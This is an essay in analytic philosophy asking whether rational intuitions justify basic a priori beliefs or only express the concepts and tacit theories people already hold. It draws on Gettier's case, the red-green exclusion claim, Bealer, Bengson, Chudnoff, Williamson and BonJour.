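# Rational intuition: a source of basic a priori beliefs, or an expression of the concepts we already use

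## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Rational intuition is the state in which a claim seems true to a person on reflection alone, usually as something that must or could be so. Philosophers rely on such states all the time but disagree about their value. For example, the claim that nothing can be red and green all over at once seems true to most people as soon as they think about it, without their inspecting any coloured surfaces. In a story that the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published in 1963, a man called Smith holds a true and well-supported belief about some coins. Most philosophers who read it judge from the story alone that Smith's belief is not knowledge.

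The dispute is about what these reactions are evidence of. One side takes them to justify beliefs about colours and about knowledge. The other thinks they only reveal the categories, concepts or unspoken theories the reader brought to the question.

### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) attacked the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, on which a person knows that P if and only if P is true, she believes that P, and she is justified in believing that P. He found versions of the theory in Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and disputed one half of it, the claim that the three conditions together are enough for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if someone is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q for that reason, she is justified in believing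 Q as well.

Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he infers the vaguer claim that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it.

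The vaguer claim is therefore true. Smith believes it, and on Gettier's assumptions he is justified in believing it. But it is true because of the number of coins in Smith's own pocket, which he does not know, while he believes it because he counted the coins in the pocket of a man who will not get the job. Gettier thought it clear that Smith does not know the claim. If he is right, someone can meet all three conditions without having knowledge, so the theory is false. The case does not challenge the other half of the theory, that knowledge requires justified true belief.

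Philosophers call this way of arguing the method of cases. Someone states a general theory, describes a real or imagined situation, and compares what the theory implies about the situation with what seems true of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives a moral example: a surgeon could save five patients by secretly taking the organs of one healthy visitor. Doing so seems wrong, which counts against the theory that an act is right whenever it produces the most well-being. Ahlstrom (2009), in *Intuitions in Epistemology*, finds the same procedure in work on meaning and on personal identity, and describes it as testing definitions against intuitions "and the concepts that they are taken to reveal". This wording leans towards the view that intuitions express concepts we already use.

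Gettier's argument works even if Smith doesn't exist, because a theory of what knowledge is covers every possible case, so one possible exception refutes it. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), a leading defence of intuition as evidence, George Bealer therefore identifies two intuitions in a case like Gettier's. One is that such a situation could arise, and the other is that the concept of knowledge would not apply to the person in it.

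The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* reports a disagreement over what exactly the reader of a Gettier case judges. Timothy Williamson takes the reader to judge that if the case had occurred, it would have been one of justified true belief without knowledge. Anna-Sara Malmgren replies that the stories are incomplete. In a variant about whether someone in Smith's office owns a Ford, the text leaves open that Smith has good independent evidence about a second colleague who does own one, in which case he would know that someone there owns a Ford. If the nearest possible version of the story were like this, Williamson's conditional would be false. The story would still convince us that justified true belief without knowledge is possible, so Malmgren concludes that the reader judges only this. Her claim is weaker than Williamson's but is enough to refute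 the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

The red-green claim is a different sort of example because it is general and philosophers usually treat it as something to explain rather than as a test of a theory. Rationalists, who hold that rational intuition justifies some beliefs that experience does not, have long cited it as an example of such a belief.

### Three distinctions that do not coincide

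A person's justification is *a priori* when it does not rest on experience, beyond the experience she needed to acquire the concepts involved. Otherwise it is *a posteriori*, or empirical. A person may well need to have seen colours to understand the red-green claim, but on this definition that experience is not part of her evidence for it. "Experience" has to cover more than the five senses here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes introspection and the sense of one's own bodily position, since otherwise a person's belief that she has a headache would count as a priori.

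A *necessary* truth could not have been false, while a *contingent* truth could have been. This distinction doesn't depend on how anyone finds out that something is true. The distinction between *analytic* and *synthetic* truths is about meaning. A sentence is analytic, in the traditional sense used here, if replacing its terms with synonyms turns it into a truth of logic. For example, "All vixens are female" becomes "all female foxes are female", which is true whatever foxes are like. All other truths are synthetic.

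There are well-known counterexamples to equating any two of the a priori, the necessary and the analytic, though many philosophers once thought all three coincided.

Saul Kripke argued that a truth can be known a priori without being necessary. His example is the metre stick in Paris. Suppose people fix the reference of "one metre" as the length that this stick actually has at a certain moment. Anyone who knows this can know, without measuring, that the stick is one metre long at that moment. They need experience only to establish that the stick exists. Yet the truth is contingent, because the stick could have been longer or shorter then. "One metre" names a particular length, and it still names that length when we describe situations in which the stick has a different one.

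"Water is H2O" is not analytic, because replacing "water" with a dictionary synonym does not turn it into a truth of logic. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O. Many philosophers nevertheless hold that this is a necessary truth, since a liquid with a different composition would not have been water, however much it resembled it. Some philosophers say instead that the composition of water is contingent, and that the only necessary truth here is the general one that a substance's basic elements give its essence.

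*A priori but not analytic.* The red-green claim belongs in this category, at least by the traditional test. The definition of "vixen" includes "female", but "red" has no evident definition that includes "not green", and substituting synonyms does not turn the claim into a truth of logic. So the claim looks synthetic, but it also looks a priori and necessary. That combination is the hard one to explain, because neither observation nor definition seems to account for our confidence in the claim. Someone who doubts that the claim is synthetic can look for a suitable definition, but it must not already assume that the colours exclude each other.

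### Basic beliefs, and the problem that Hume and Kant left

Beliefs often get their justification from other beliefs. Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins because he believes that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins. He believes that Jones will get it because he believes that the president said so. We can then ask what justifies that belief, and so on. This series of beliefs either never ends, returns to a belief already in it, stops at a belief that has no justification, or stops at a belief whose justification does not come from other beliefs. Philosophers call this last kind of belief a *basic belief*.

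Foundationalists hold that all justification goes back to basic beliefs, and they argue for this by eliminating the alternatives. They say that an endless series of beliefs could pass justification along but would leave its origin unexplained, that a circle would let a belief support itself, and that an unjustified belief has no justification to pass on. Coherentists, their main opponents, dispute that support runs in a single line and say that beliefs are justified by how well the whole body of them fits together. Alvin Goldman points out in *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism?* that foundationalism commits its adherents to non-inferential justification, which they usually look for in introspection, perception and memory.

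Those candidates cannot justify the red-green claim. Looking at a tomato can show that it is red, but not that it could not have been green all over as well. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perception can indicate that something is true, and hence possible, but seems incapable of showing that anything is necessary. If the belief about red and green is basic, its justification comes from somewhere else. Rational intuition is the obvious candidate, but not the only one. Crispin Wright proposes that people are entitled to accept the laws of logic without evidence, because inquiry cannot proceed without them. Sources of evidence face a parallel regress if we may trust each source only after another has confirmed its reliability, which is why Bealer tries to explain what makes a source basic.

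David Hume thought that reason alone discovers only relations of ideas, and that everything else is a matter of fact, which we need experience to know. Bealer traces to Hume the later doctrine, popular with the logical positivists, that all conceptual intuitions are analytic. The red-green claim is hard to reconcile with that doctrine, as are others on Bealer's list, such as the claim that a part of a part of a region is a part of that region. Immanuel Kant held that some a priori truths are synthetic, such as the claim that every event has a cause, and asked how this could be. He answered that the mind contributes the forms in which it orders experience, so it can know in advance what any experience will conform to. (Many physicists now believe that some subatomic events are random. If they are right, Kant may have had a priori justification for a falsehood, and such justification is fallible.)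 The American philosopher C. I. Lewis later reworked Kant's answer by treating the forms as something we choose.

Kant's answer could mean that we learn by reflection about the objects we experience, or that we learn only about how we arrange them. The present dispute comes from that ambiguity.

### What the two views say

According to the *source view*, having the rational intuition that p gives a person some justification for believing p itself. This justification does not come from experience or from her other beliefs, and further evidence may defeat it. The intuition in the red-green case justifies a belief about colours, and the intuition in the Gettier case justifies a belief about knowledge.

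According to the *framework view*, a person has the rational intuition that p because of a conceptual framework, concept or tacit theory she already uses, and the intuition is at most evidence of what that framework, concept or theory contains. The intuition about Smith shows how she classifies Smith, but not whether there is a further fact about knowledge for her to get right.

This second definition combines a claim about where intuitions come from with a claim about what they can support. Only the claim about support contradicts the source view. People on both sides often slide from one claim to the other, so it helps to distinguish an intuition's *target*, which is what it is about, from its *source*, which is what produces and warrants it. "Source" has a different meaning in "source view", which is a view about what intuition is a source of and leaves open where intuition itself comes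 from. The subtitle of Goldman's *Philosophical intuitions* (2007) lists target, source and epistemic status as separate topics.

The main division over the target of philosophical analysis is between mentalism and extra-mentalism. Mentalists think that analysis is about concepts in the head. As Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009) explain in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, a mentalist would redescribe Gettier's result as showing that we are willing to apply the concept *justified true belief* to Smith but unwilling to apply the concept *knowledge*. Mentalism is attractive because someone who has mastered a concept is well placed to say when she would apply it, which explains how she can investigate it from an armchair. But many philosophers do not think they are studying concepts. Theodore Sider, whom Earlenbaugh and Molyneux quote, writes of metaphysics,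 "I am after the truth about what there is". An extra-mentalist accepts that description, and takes Gettier to have been asking about knowledge itself.

We cannot infer the target of an intuition directly from its source. Perceptions are also states of the mind, as Earlenbaugh and Molyneux remark, and they reliably indicate things outside it. Likewise, a person who studies a map in a closed room gets all her new beliefs from the map, but those beliefs are about the town. Whether she is justified depends on how the map was drawn. A philosopher can therefore grant that intuitions come entirely from concepts and still hold that they justify beliefs about the world, provided she can explain what connects the concepts to the world.

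In one such proposal, Bealer argues that full possession of a concept partly consists in having intuitions that would be largely true in good enough cognitive conditions. In another, Carrie Jenkins, who also uses the comparison with maps, argues that experience has shaped our basic concepts and that their usefulness would be a miracle if they did not fit the world, so we can learn about the world by examining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jenkins's account proves too much, since it would let someone know a priori that there are, or once were, foxes. This objection counts against the particular connection Jenkins draws between concepts and the world, but it does not show that every such connection would fail. A defender of the framework view who starts from the origin of intuitions in concepts still needs an argument for that broader claim.

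### Three versions of the framework view

Philosophers who accept the framework view differ over what underlies an intuition. Lewis holds that it is a *chosen framework*, a set of categories, definitions and rules of inference that a community adopts to sort its experience and could exchange for another. For example, we sort surfaces by a scheme that gives each point one colour, and "nothing is red and green all over" states a rule of that scheme. The rule can be inconvenient, but it cannot be false in the way a report about tomatoes can, because the scheme determines in advance what counts as a red surface.

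In another version, intuitions express a *psychological concept*, which is a structure in a person's mind. Goldman (2002), in *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence*, argues that a person's intuitions are evidence about the content of her own concept. No one need have chosen that concept, and two people's concepts of knowledge may differ. A person's intuition can be mistaken, because she can misjudge how her own concept applies. But if two people with different concepts disagree about Smith, they can both be right, each about her own concept.

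The remaining version appeals to a *tacit theory*, a body of beliefs about the subject that the person holds without having spelled it out. Gilbert Harman says something close to this about ethics. On his view, when we test a moral principle against our reactions to cases like that of the surgeon, we test it against moral views we tacitly hold, not against the world. Unlike a rule of classification, a tacit theory can be false. It can also have good evidence behind it, in which case an intuition that expresses it may well be worth taking seriously. But any support that p then receives comes from whatever supports the theory, so the belief that p is not basic.

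## What a rational intuition is

Whether an intuition can justify a basic belief depends partly on what kind of state an intuition is. Philosophers have taken intuitions to be beliefs, dispositions to believe, or conscious states of a separate kind. If having an intuition that p is just believing that p, it is hard to see how the intuition could justify the belief.

These proposals apply to fewer mental states than the everyday word "intuition" does. An experienced nurse may sense that a newborn has sepsis before she can say why, and psychologists call that an intuition too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets such cases aside and suggests that the nurse may be having a trained perceptual experience.

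### Intuitions as opinions

David Lewis wrote that "Our 'intuitions' are simply opinions". On this account, a person has the intuition that p if and only if she believes that p. The account requires no mental state other than belief, which everyone already accepts, and it fits the fact that people usually believe what they find intuitive.

Something can seem true to a person who no longer believes it. Most people find it obvious that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Logicians call this the naive truth schema. When applied to "This sentence is not true", the schema implies that the sentence is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, reports that he no longer believes the schema because of this paradox, but that it still seems true to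 him. He compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

A similar case in set theory is naive comprehension, the principle that for any condition there is a set containing all and only the things that meet it. But the set of all things that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Mathematicians therefore reject the principle, though many still find it intuitive.

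A person can also believe something without having an intuition of it. Bealer believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, although they seem neither true nor false to him. Bengson's example in *The Intellectual Given* (2015) is that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1 + 1728 and 729 + 1000). In his telling, the mathematician Ramanujan saw this at once when he noticed the number on a cab, while the rest of us believe it because someone told us.

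A defender of Lewis could reply that the logician believes both the truth schema and its negation. But people who hold inconsistent beliefs usually haven't noticed the conflict. The logician has noticed it, and she will neither assert the schema nor use it as a premise. The only remaining reason to say she believes it is that it still seems true to her, and the account was meant to explain that seeming.

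Some philosophers and psychologists restrict intuitions to beliefs that a person has not consciously inferred from other beliefs. This still includes the belief that it is raining, formed by looking out of the window. Kirk Ludwig sets a stricter condition, that the belief come solely from competence with the concepts involved. But he too treats every intuition as a belief, so he faces the same problem with the truth schema.

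### Inclinations to believe

Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that move us towards accepting a claim "without taking us all the way to acceptance". This fits the logician better, because she can feel drawn to the schema and hold back. As a general account, though, it lets in too much. Someone may be disposed to believe that there is a dog behind her, in that she would believe it if she turned round, without having any intuition about dogs. Ernest Sosa therefore proposed that to have the intuition that p is to be disposed to believe p merely on the basis of understanding it. This excludes the dog. (Whether understanding a claim can also justify believing it is a further question.)

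But a person can be disposed to believe something while not thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone driving home in heavy traffic who would find the naive comprehension principle for sets compelling if asked about it. She has this disposition throughout the drive, but she is not having an intuition about sets. A defender of the dispositional account can answer that an intuition is a *felt* inclination to believe, so she has one only when she is conscious of it.

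Bengson describes two people to show that felt inclinations and intuitions are different things. One is a scientist who has read decisive evidence against his theory of why the Rocky Mountain locust disappeared. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels drawn to it because he badly wants it to be right. This case doesn't count against Sosa's account, because the scientist's inclination comes from a wish and not from understanding.

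Bengson's other example is more of a problem. A philosopher is certain that everything is physical, and hence that there could not be zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness. When she considers the matter, it still strikes her that zombies are possible, but she trusts her theory so completely that she feels no temptation to believe that they are. If such a person is possible, someone can have an intuition without feeling inclined to believe it.

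Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux, who defend the inclination account, answer such cases by comparing inclinations to forces. A boat stays where it is when wind and current push it equally hard in opposite directions, but both are still pushing. Similarly, the philosopher may still be inclined to believe that zombies are possible, even though a stronger inclination outweighs this one. Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, asks whether the outweighed inclination is conscious. An unconscious inclination cannot be the intuition, which is conscious. People should be able to notice a conscious one, but Chudnoff cannot. He knows what it is like to feel inclined both to think that the US Senate will pass a decent health care bill and to think that it won't. He feels nothing like that when he considers the claim that there is a set of all the ordinals (the numbers, finite and infinite,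 that mark positions in a series), which he finds intuitive but knows is false.

This challenge is fair but not decisive. An inclination about politics comes with a weighing of evidence, so we should not expect an inclination about sets to feel the same. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux can say that when the claim strikes Chudnoff as true, this is just his outweighed inclination to believe it. But then they have to give up the natural explanation that a reader of Gettier feels inclined to deny that Smith knows *because* it strikes her that he doesn't, since nothing can explain itself.

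### Seemings and presentations

Bealer holds that to have the intuition that p is for it to seem to you that p. "Seem" here refers to a conscious episode, rather than serving as a hedge as it does in "he seems to be out". He gives the example of de Morgan's laws, one of which is that "not both P and Q" is equivalent to "either not P or not Q". Someone reading this law for the first time may have no sense of whether it is true, but after a moment's reflection it suddenly seems true. Philosophers call this kind of state an intellectual seeming, since neither the senses nor introspection produces it. Bealer treats it as primitive, meaning that we cannot analyse it into beliefs, inclinations or anything else. Michael Huemer also takes intuitions to be seemings, while Ole Koksvik describes them as experiences that push a person to believe something.

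Bengson thinks critics can fairly complain if the notion of seeming is left unexplained, so he tries to explain it. A hope that it will rain has a content but does not represent the world as rainy, whereas a belief that it is raining does. An experience of seeing rain also *presents* the world as rainy, so that the person has the impression that it is raining. Bengson calls states that present the world in this way presentations, and argues that intuitions are among them. Presentations come to us unbidden, and we do not consciously form them on the basis of other mental states. They can be vivid or hazy, and they tend to prompt a matching belief and make that belief seem fitting.

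He adds that an intuition must be direct. A driver sees that her tank is empty only indirectly, by seeing the needle on the gauge. Similarly, when a long argument persuades a philosopher, the conclusion appears true to her only through the premises. When it strikes someone that identity is transitive (if a is b and b is c, then a is c), there is typically no such intermediary.

Chudnoff more specifically requires a rational intuition to have what he calls *presentational phenomenology*. An experience has this with respect to a claim when the claim seems true in it and the person also seems to be aware of something that makes it true. For example, Albert might wonder whether every diameter of a circle is a line of symmetry for it. He pictures a circle, draws some diameters in his mind, and imagines folding the circle along them. The claim then appears true to him, and according to Chudnoff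 it does so in a way that seems grounded in his awareness of what circles, diameters and lines of symmetry are. Similarly, when you look at a red car, you seem to see that it is red, and you also seem to see the redness that makes this true. Looking at a speedometer that reads 60 is different, because you seem to see that the car is doing 60, but the display only indicates this and does not make it true.

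### Williamson finds no such state

Timothy Williamson denies having these experiences. When he considers Gettier's case, he writes, "I am aware of no intellectual seeming beyond my conscious inclination to believe" the verdict. He says the same of naive comprehension, except that there he resists the inclination because he knows better. Sosa also finds nothing in intuition that corresponds to the visual experience involved in seeing. Manning, a critic of Chudnoff's later book on intuition, grants that perception plausibly has presentational phenomenology but thinks it much less clear that intuition does. One attraction he sees in inclination accounts is that they do not commit anyone to an abstract reality that makes intuitions true.

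Bengson suspects that some sceptics expect an intuition to be as rich as the experience of a colour. He points out that you can tell where your thumb is behind your back with hardly any sensation, and that this awareness still presents your thumb as being in a certain place. Chudnoff thinks the sceptics are looking for something separate from their thoughts and mental images. In his view, thoughts and images *constitute* an intuition when organised in the right way, much as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. Similarly, hearing a series of notes amounts to hearing a melody when the earlier notes raise expectations that the later ones fulfil, and a listener who searched for the melody as an extra sound would not find it.

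This explains how a careful observer could miss an intuition he had. But someone who had no such experiences would also find nothing, and Chudnoff leaves open what the right organisation is. Williamson could agree that Albert's thoughts fall into place, but say that the result is a strong inclination to believe.

Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, relies less on introspection. He argues that paradoxes force us to distinguish how things intuitively appear from what a person judges, just as an illusion in which parallel lines look tilted forces us to distinguish visual appearance from visual judgement. This is a good reason to reject Lewis's account, but it does not show that the appearance is more than an inclination the person resists.

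Williamson also argues from the way philosophers talk. They call it counterintuitive to say that there are no mountains, yet we know that there are mountains from experience, not rational intuition. So perhaps "intuition" in philosophy never referred to a special state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "counterintuitive" may here mean only that the claim contradicts something we have excellent reason to believe. Alternatively, we may find it counterintuitive that no arrangement of matter could amount to a mountain, and the denial of that claim could well be the content of a rational intuition. Either reading is plausible enough that usage won't settle whether the state exists.

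### Seeming necessary

If there are intellectual seemings, not all of them are rational intuitions. Bealer's test for a rational intuition is that it presents itself as necessary. Most people have the intuition that a house will fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it, which Bealer calls a physical intuition. It does not seem that the house *must* fall, because we can see that it could stay where it is or even rise into the air. By contrast, it seems that if P is true, then not-not-P must be true.

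The simplest definition that includes this is that a person has a rational intuition that p if and only if it intellectually seems to her that *necessarily* p. But then nobody could have one without the concept of necessity. Suppose a child hears that Ann is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Carl, and realizes that Ann is taller than Carl. This looks like a good example of rational intuition, even though the child may never have thought about what holds in every possible situation. The definition also fits badly with intuitions about what is possible. For a reader of Gettier to have the intuition that someone could be in Smith's position, it would have to seem to her that this is *necessarily* possible, and few readers have had such a complicated thought.

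Joel Pust proposed a looser definition, on which someone also has a rational intuition that p if p intellectually seems true to her and would seem necessary if she considered whether it was. The child then has a rational intuition, but the intuition about the house still isn't one. However, whether the child has one depends on how she would react to a question nobody has asked her, so she may be unable to tell by introspection. This is awkward for anyone who rejected dispositional accounts on the ground that we can introspect our intuitions but not our dispositions.

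Bengson does not require intuitions to be about what is necessary or possible, partly because he thinks such a requirement would over-intellectualise them. He therefore needs another way to distinguish a priori intuitions from physical intuitions, and suggests that a link to understanding might provide it. A claim may seem necessary to a person who cannot see why it must be true. Laurence BonJour reserves the term "rational insight" for cases in which the person does see why.

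### Sellars's dilemma

Someone who grants that there are intellectual seemings can still ask how they could justify anything. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that sense experience is "given", in the sense that it can support beliefs without needing any support itself. Philosophers now usually put his argument as a dilemma, and it applies to intuition as well:

1. Any state that might justify a basic belief either has a content, because it represents something as being so, or has none.
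2. If it has a content, that content could be false, so the state needs justification itself.
3. If it has no content, it neither agrees nor conflicts with any claim, so it cannot be a reason to believe one claim and not another.
4. So no state can justify a belief without needing justification itself.

If this is right, there are no basic beliefs. An intuition is always an intuition *that* something is the case, so it has content. Anyone who wants intuitions to justify basic beliefs has to reject step 2.

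Bengson replies that presentations are passive. When a person believes something, she takes a position, and we can ask whether she ought to have taken it. A presentation just happens to her. Nobody asks what evidence she had for seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, even though the experience has a false content. We ask for her evidence only if she goes on to believe that they are unequal. This part of the reply convincingly shows that a state can have a content, even a false one, without needing justification.

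The fact that presentations need no justification does not show that they can *give* it. Imagining a beach ball in the water requires no evidence, but it gives no reason to believe that a ball is there. Bengson answers that someone imagining a ball lacks the impression that there is one in front of her, which a person who sees a ball has. Someone who believes that things are as her experience presents them, and has no reason to doubt it, is believing as she should, unlike someone who believes the opposite for no reason. Bengson concludes that a presentation gives a person some justification for believing its content as long as she has no reason to question it.

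Chudnoff (2010), in *The nature of intuitive justification*, calls his version of this idea phenomenal dogmatism. If it intuitively seems to you that p, the experience's presentational phenomenology gives you some justification for believing p, which further evidence may defeat. "Dogmatism" here means that you don't first have to show that your seemings are reliable. Some philosophers think that you do need some prior warrant for trusting them. Bengson replies that even then the presentation would be what justifies the belief, and the warrant would only be a condition for its doing so.

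The answer faces a difficulty about where presentations come from. Suppose someone's upbringing has left her with a tacit theory that promises to foreigners are not binding. She reads a story in which a man breaks such a promise, and it strikes her that he did nothing wrong. This can count as a presentation, because she did not consciously infer it and Bengson's account is neutral about the unconscious processes behind an intuition. So if she has no reason to question it, she has some justification for her verdict, though none for the theory that produced it. A dogmatist can accept this result and add that she loses the justification once she learns why the verdict struck her. But it is strange that a prejudice should gain support by working unconsciously. If Harman is right that our moral intuitions express tacit views, the problem may be common.

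Chudnoff's stricter requirement might exclude her, since she may not seem to be aware of anything that makes the verdict true. But it may also exclude many respectable intuitions. Albert can say what he seemed to be aware of. It is much less clear what a reader of Gettier seems to be aware of that makes it true that Smith lacks knowledge. Chudnoff says such awareness can be obscure, like seeing a friend across a dark and smoky club. He requires only that a person *seem* to be aware of something, so an intuition of a false claim, such as naive comprehension, could meet the requirement. Neither he nor Bengson makes the justification depend on whether intuitions are usually true, and Bengson says so explicitly. They have an answer to Sellars, but they have not yet given a reason to think that philosophers who rely on intuition will usually be right.

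### What each side needs

The dogmatist version of the source view requires a conscious state that is distinct from belief and does not need justification. If Williamson is right that there are only inclinations to believe, this version fails, because an inclination to believe something is not in general a reason to believe it, as the example of the scientist and his locusts shows. Other versions do not require such a state. On Sosa's or Ludwig's account, one can hold that a belief is justified when it comes from understanding alone, whatever the experience is like. Lewis's account is the hardest to combine with the source view, because a mere opinion that p is not evidence for p.

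The framework view is compatible with all of these accounts. A tacit theory or a concept could produce opinions, inclinations or seemings, and each would be some evidence of what produced it. Greve accepts that intuitive appearances exist but doubts that they have much value as evidence on interesting questions. Bengson's account leaves open what intuitions are about. He notes that someone who thinks, as Locke did, that claims about numbers and morality are really about ideas in the mind could accept his account. If both views were right, the intuition about Smith would present a fact about the reader's concept of knowledge as being so, and would still justify believing it.

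## Rational insight into properties

Laurence BonJour thinks that a person can sometimes see *why* a claim has to be true by grasping the properties it is about, which is more than having the claim strike her as true. *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) contrasts this view with two kinds of empiricism. Radical empiricists such as W. V. Quine deny that a priori justification exists. Moderate empiricists accept it, but explain it by our knowledge of meanings or our grasp of concepts. BonJour, a rationalist, holds that a priori justification comes from insight into reality that we cannot analyse into anything simpler. He calls his rationalism moderate because he admits that insight can be mistaken.

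If he is right, the source view is true in its strongest form. The red-green belief would be a basic belief about the colours themselves, and anyone who saw why it was true would have good reason to expect it to be true, which dogmatism does not guarantee.

### From red and green to their exclusion

BonJour begins with someone who understands the claim that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. She knows what it is for a surface to be red and for one to be green, but so far she has no reason to accept the claim.

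She then thinks about the two properties together and grasps that they exclude each other. *The Rationalist's Dilemma* (Morlock, 2006) quotes BonJour as writing that the two colours are by nature "such as to preclude their being jointly realized". Her insight is meant to be a discovery about the colours, not just a failure to picture a surface that has both.

In grasping the exclusion, she sees that the claim must be true. Surfaces she has never looked at cannot be exceptions, because if they are red they have the same property she has been thinking about. This would explain how a moment's thought can justify a belief about every possible surface. BonJour thinks the insight is immediate rather than inferred, and that she needs no proof. He also thinks the relation between the colours would hold even if nobody had words for it, whereas C. I. Lewis takes the red-green claim to state a rule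 of our scheme for sorting surfaces.

Bealer could describe the same woman by saying that the claim seems necessarily true to her. BonJour thinks insight involves more than this, and describes it as governed by reason and "anything but arbitrary in character". One of his earlier examples suggests why this matters to him. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour judges the belief unjustified because Norman has no reason, from his own point of view, to hold it. If the red-green claim merely occurred to someone and seemed necessary, she would be in much the same position. She would be better placed if she saw what about the colours rules out the combination.

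According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour later added that the appearances on which a priori justification rests are more like perceptual sensations than appearances *that* something is so. This brings back Sellars's dilemma, since a state that doesn't present something as being so seems unable to support one claim over another. BonJour could answer that awareness of red and green supports the red-green claim because the claim is about those very properties, but this would require the properties themselves to be present to the mind in some way.

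### Insights that turn out to be wrong

Gilbert Harman doubts that we learn anything about colours through rational insight. If I cannot imagine a surface that is both red and green all over, he says, I have so far learned only about my imagination. He also describes an object that looks red from one angle and green from a slightly different one. Perhaps we could call it both red and green all over, although nobody can see both colours at once.

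BonJour replies that he never took insight to be infallible. He holds that an *apparent* rational insight justifies a belief, and a person can have one even if the claim is false. A defender could also narrow the claim to hold only that nothing can look red and green all over from the same angle in the same light, which seems just as obvious as the original. Harman's object would then be a case that supporters of the first wording had overlooked, but they would still have been right that the colours exclude each other in ordinary cases.

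The drawback of appealing to apparent insight is that it makes genuine insight unnecessary for justification. Someone with an apparent insight into a false claim cannot have seen why it is true, so if her belief is justified, the justification comes from her *seeming* to see why. BonJour's view is then close to Chudnoff's, on which a person seems to be aware of something that makes the claim true. BonJour wants more than Chudnoff does, however. In the chapter *Epistemological objections to rationalism*, he says that an apparent insight clearly provides some sort of reason for believing a claim, but his concern is whether it provides a compelling reason to think the claim is true. It can do so only if apparent insights are usually genuine.

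### Reasoning beyond what we observe

BonJour concedes that he cannot prove his view to a sceptic. An a priori argument for it would assume what the sceptic doubts, and an inference from observations would itself need a priori justification. He relies partly on examples such as the red-green claim, and partly on an argument that without a priori justification we would lose most of what we take ourselves to know. Based on Morlock's reconstruction, the argument runs as follows:

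1. Experience directly justifies some beliefs, but we take ourselves to be justified in many others, such as beliefs about the past and the future.
2. We can justify these further beliefs only by inferring them from what experience directly justifies.
3. Experience cannot by itself justify a step to a conclusion that goes beyond it, so the step is justified a priori or not at all.
4. So if there is no a priori justification, none of the further beliefs is justified.
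5. That degree of scepticism is unacceptable.
6. So there is a priori justification.

Suppose someone sees wet streets in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight. In an encyclopedia entry quoted in Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, BonJour says that she must already have a reason to accept a conditional, here that if the streets are wet, it has probably rained. She may have learned this from earlier wet mornings. But then she relies on a further conditional, that if wet streets usually meant rain before, they probably mean rain now. She cannot simply have observed that this is true, because it connects what she has observed with what she hasn't. BonJour concludes that at some point her reason must be a priori.

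An empiricist may reject step 3. Rationalists let one insight justify a premise and another justify the principle that leads from the premise to the conclusion, so the empiricist can say that one experience justifies the premise and another the principle. BonJour needs to show that no experience could directly justify a principle of inference. He has a point, since such a principle covers cases that nobody has experienced. But insight also has trouble justifying such principles, because nothing about last year's wet mornings makes it seem that rain *must* have caused this one. BonJour would have to say that we see a weaker necessary truth, that such evidence makes rain likely.

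Morlock objects that the argument, even if it is sound, shows only that some beliefs have a priori justification, not that rational insight provides that justification. BonJour must therefore also rule out every other explanation. Crispin Wright's entitlements are one rival explanation. In *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, Wright (2018) returns to his earlier argument that non-empirical knowledge of basic logic need not rest on non-inferential insight.

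Harman offers another way to avoid scepticism. He thinks only changes to our beliefs and methods of reasoning need justification, so we are justified in keeping the ones we have until a specific challenge arises, typically a conflict among our views. Paul Boghossian replies, in his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, that we cannot tell which views conflict without already relying on rules of logic. Harman's proposal therefore cannot explain why those rules are the right ones. It also privileges any method someone happens to start with, however bad.

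### Seeing that a conclusion follows

BonJour reports that when he considers a valid inference carefully, he can simply see that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Boghossian asks whether a person must be able to see this to reason well. In his example, he learns from a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today. His calendar shows that it is the 20th, so he concludes that she is playing there today. This form of inference, from P and "if P then Q" to Q, is called *modus ponens*.

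An inference can be valid without justifying belief in its conclusion. Suppose someone knows that *x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers and that *n* is a whole number greater than 2, and immediately infers that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* is not equal to *zⁿ*. By Fermat's Last Theorem, her conclusion must be true if her premises are. But if she has never heard of the theorem and just jumps to the conclusion, she is not justified in believing it. It is natural to say that she fails to see that the conclusion follows.

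Boghossian argues that such seeing could not justify reasoning by modus ponens. Suppose he has an insight that all inferences by modus ponens are valid. To apply it to the inference about Argerich, he has to reason that any inference of this form is valid, that this one is of this form, and hence that this one is valid. That reasoning itself uses modus ponens, so he must be able to reason justifiably in this way before the insight can help him. Lewis Carroll published a similar puzzle in 1895, in which a tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles adds to an argument but still won't draw the conclusion.

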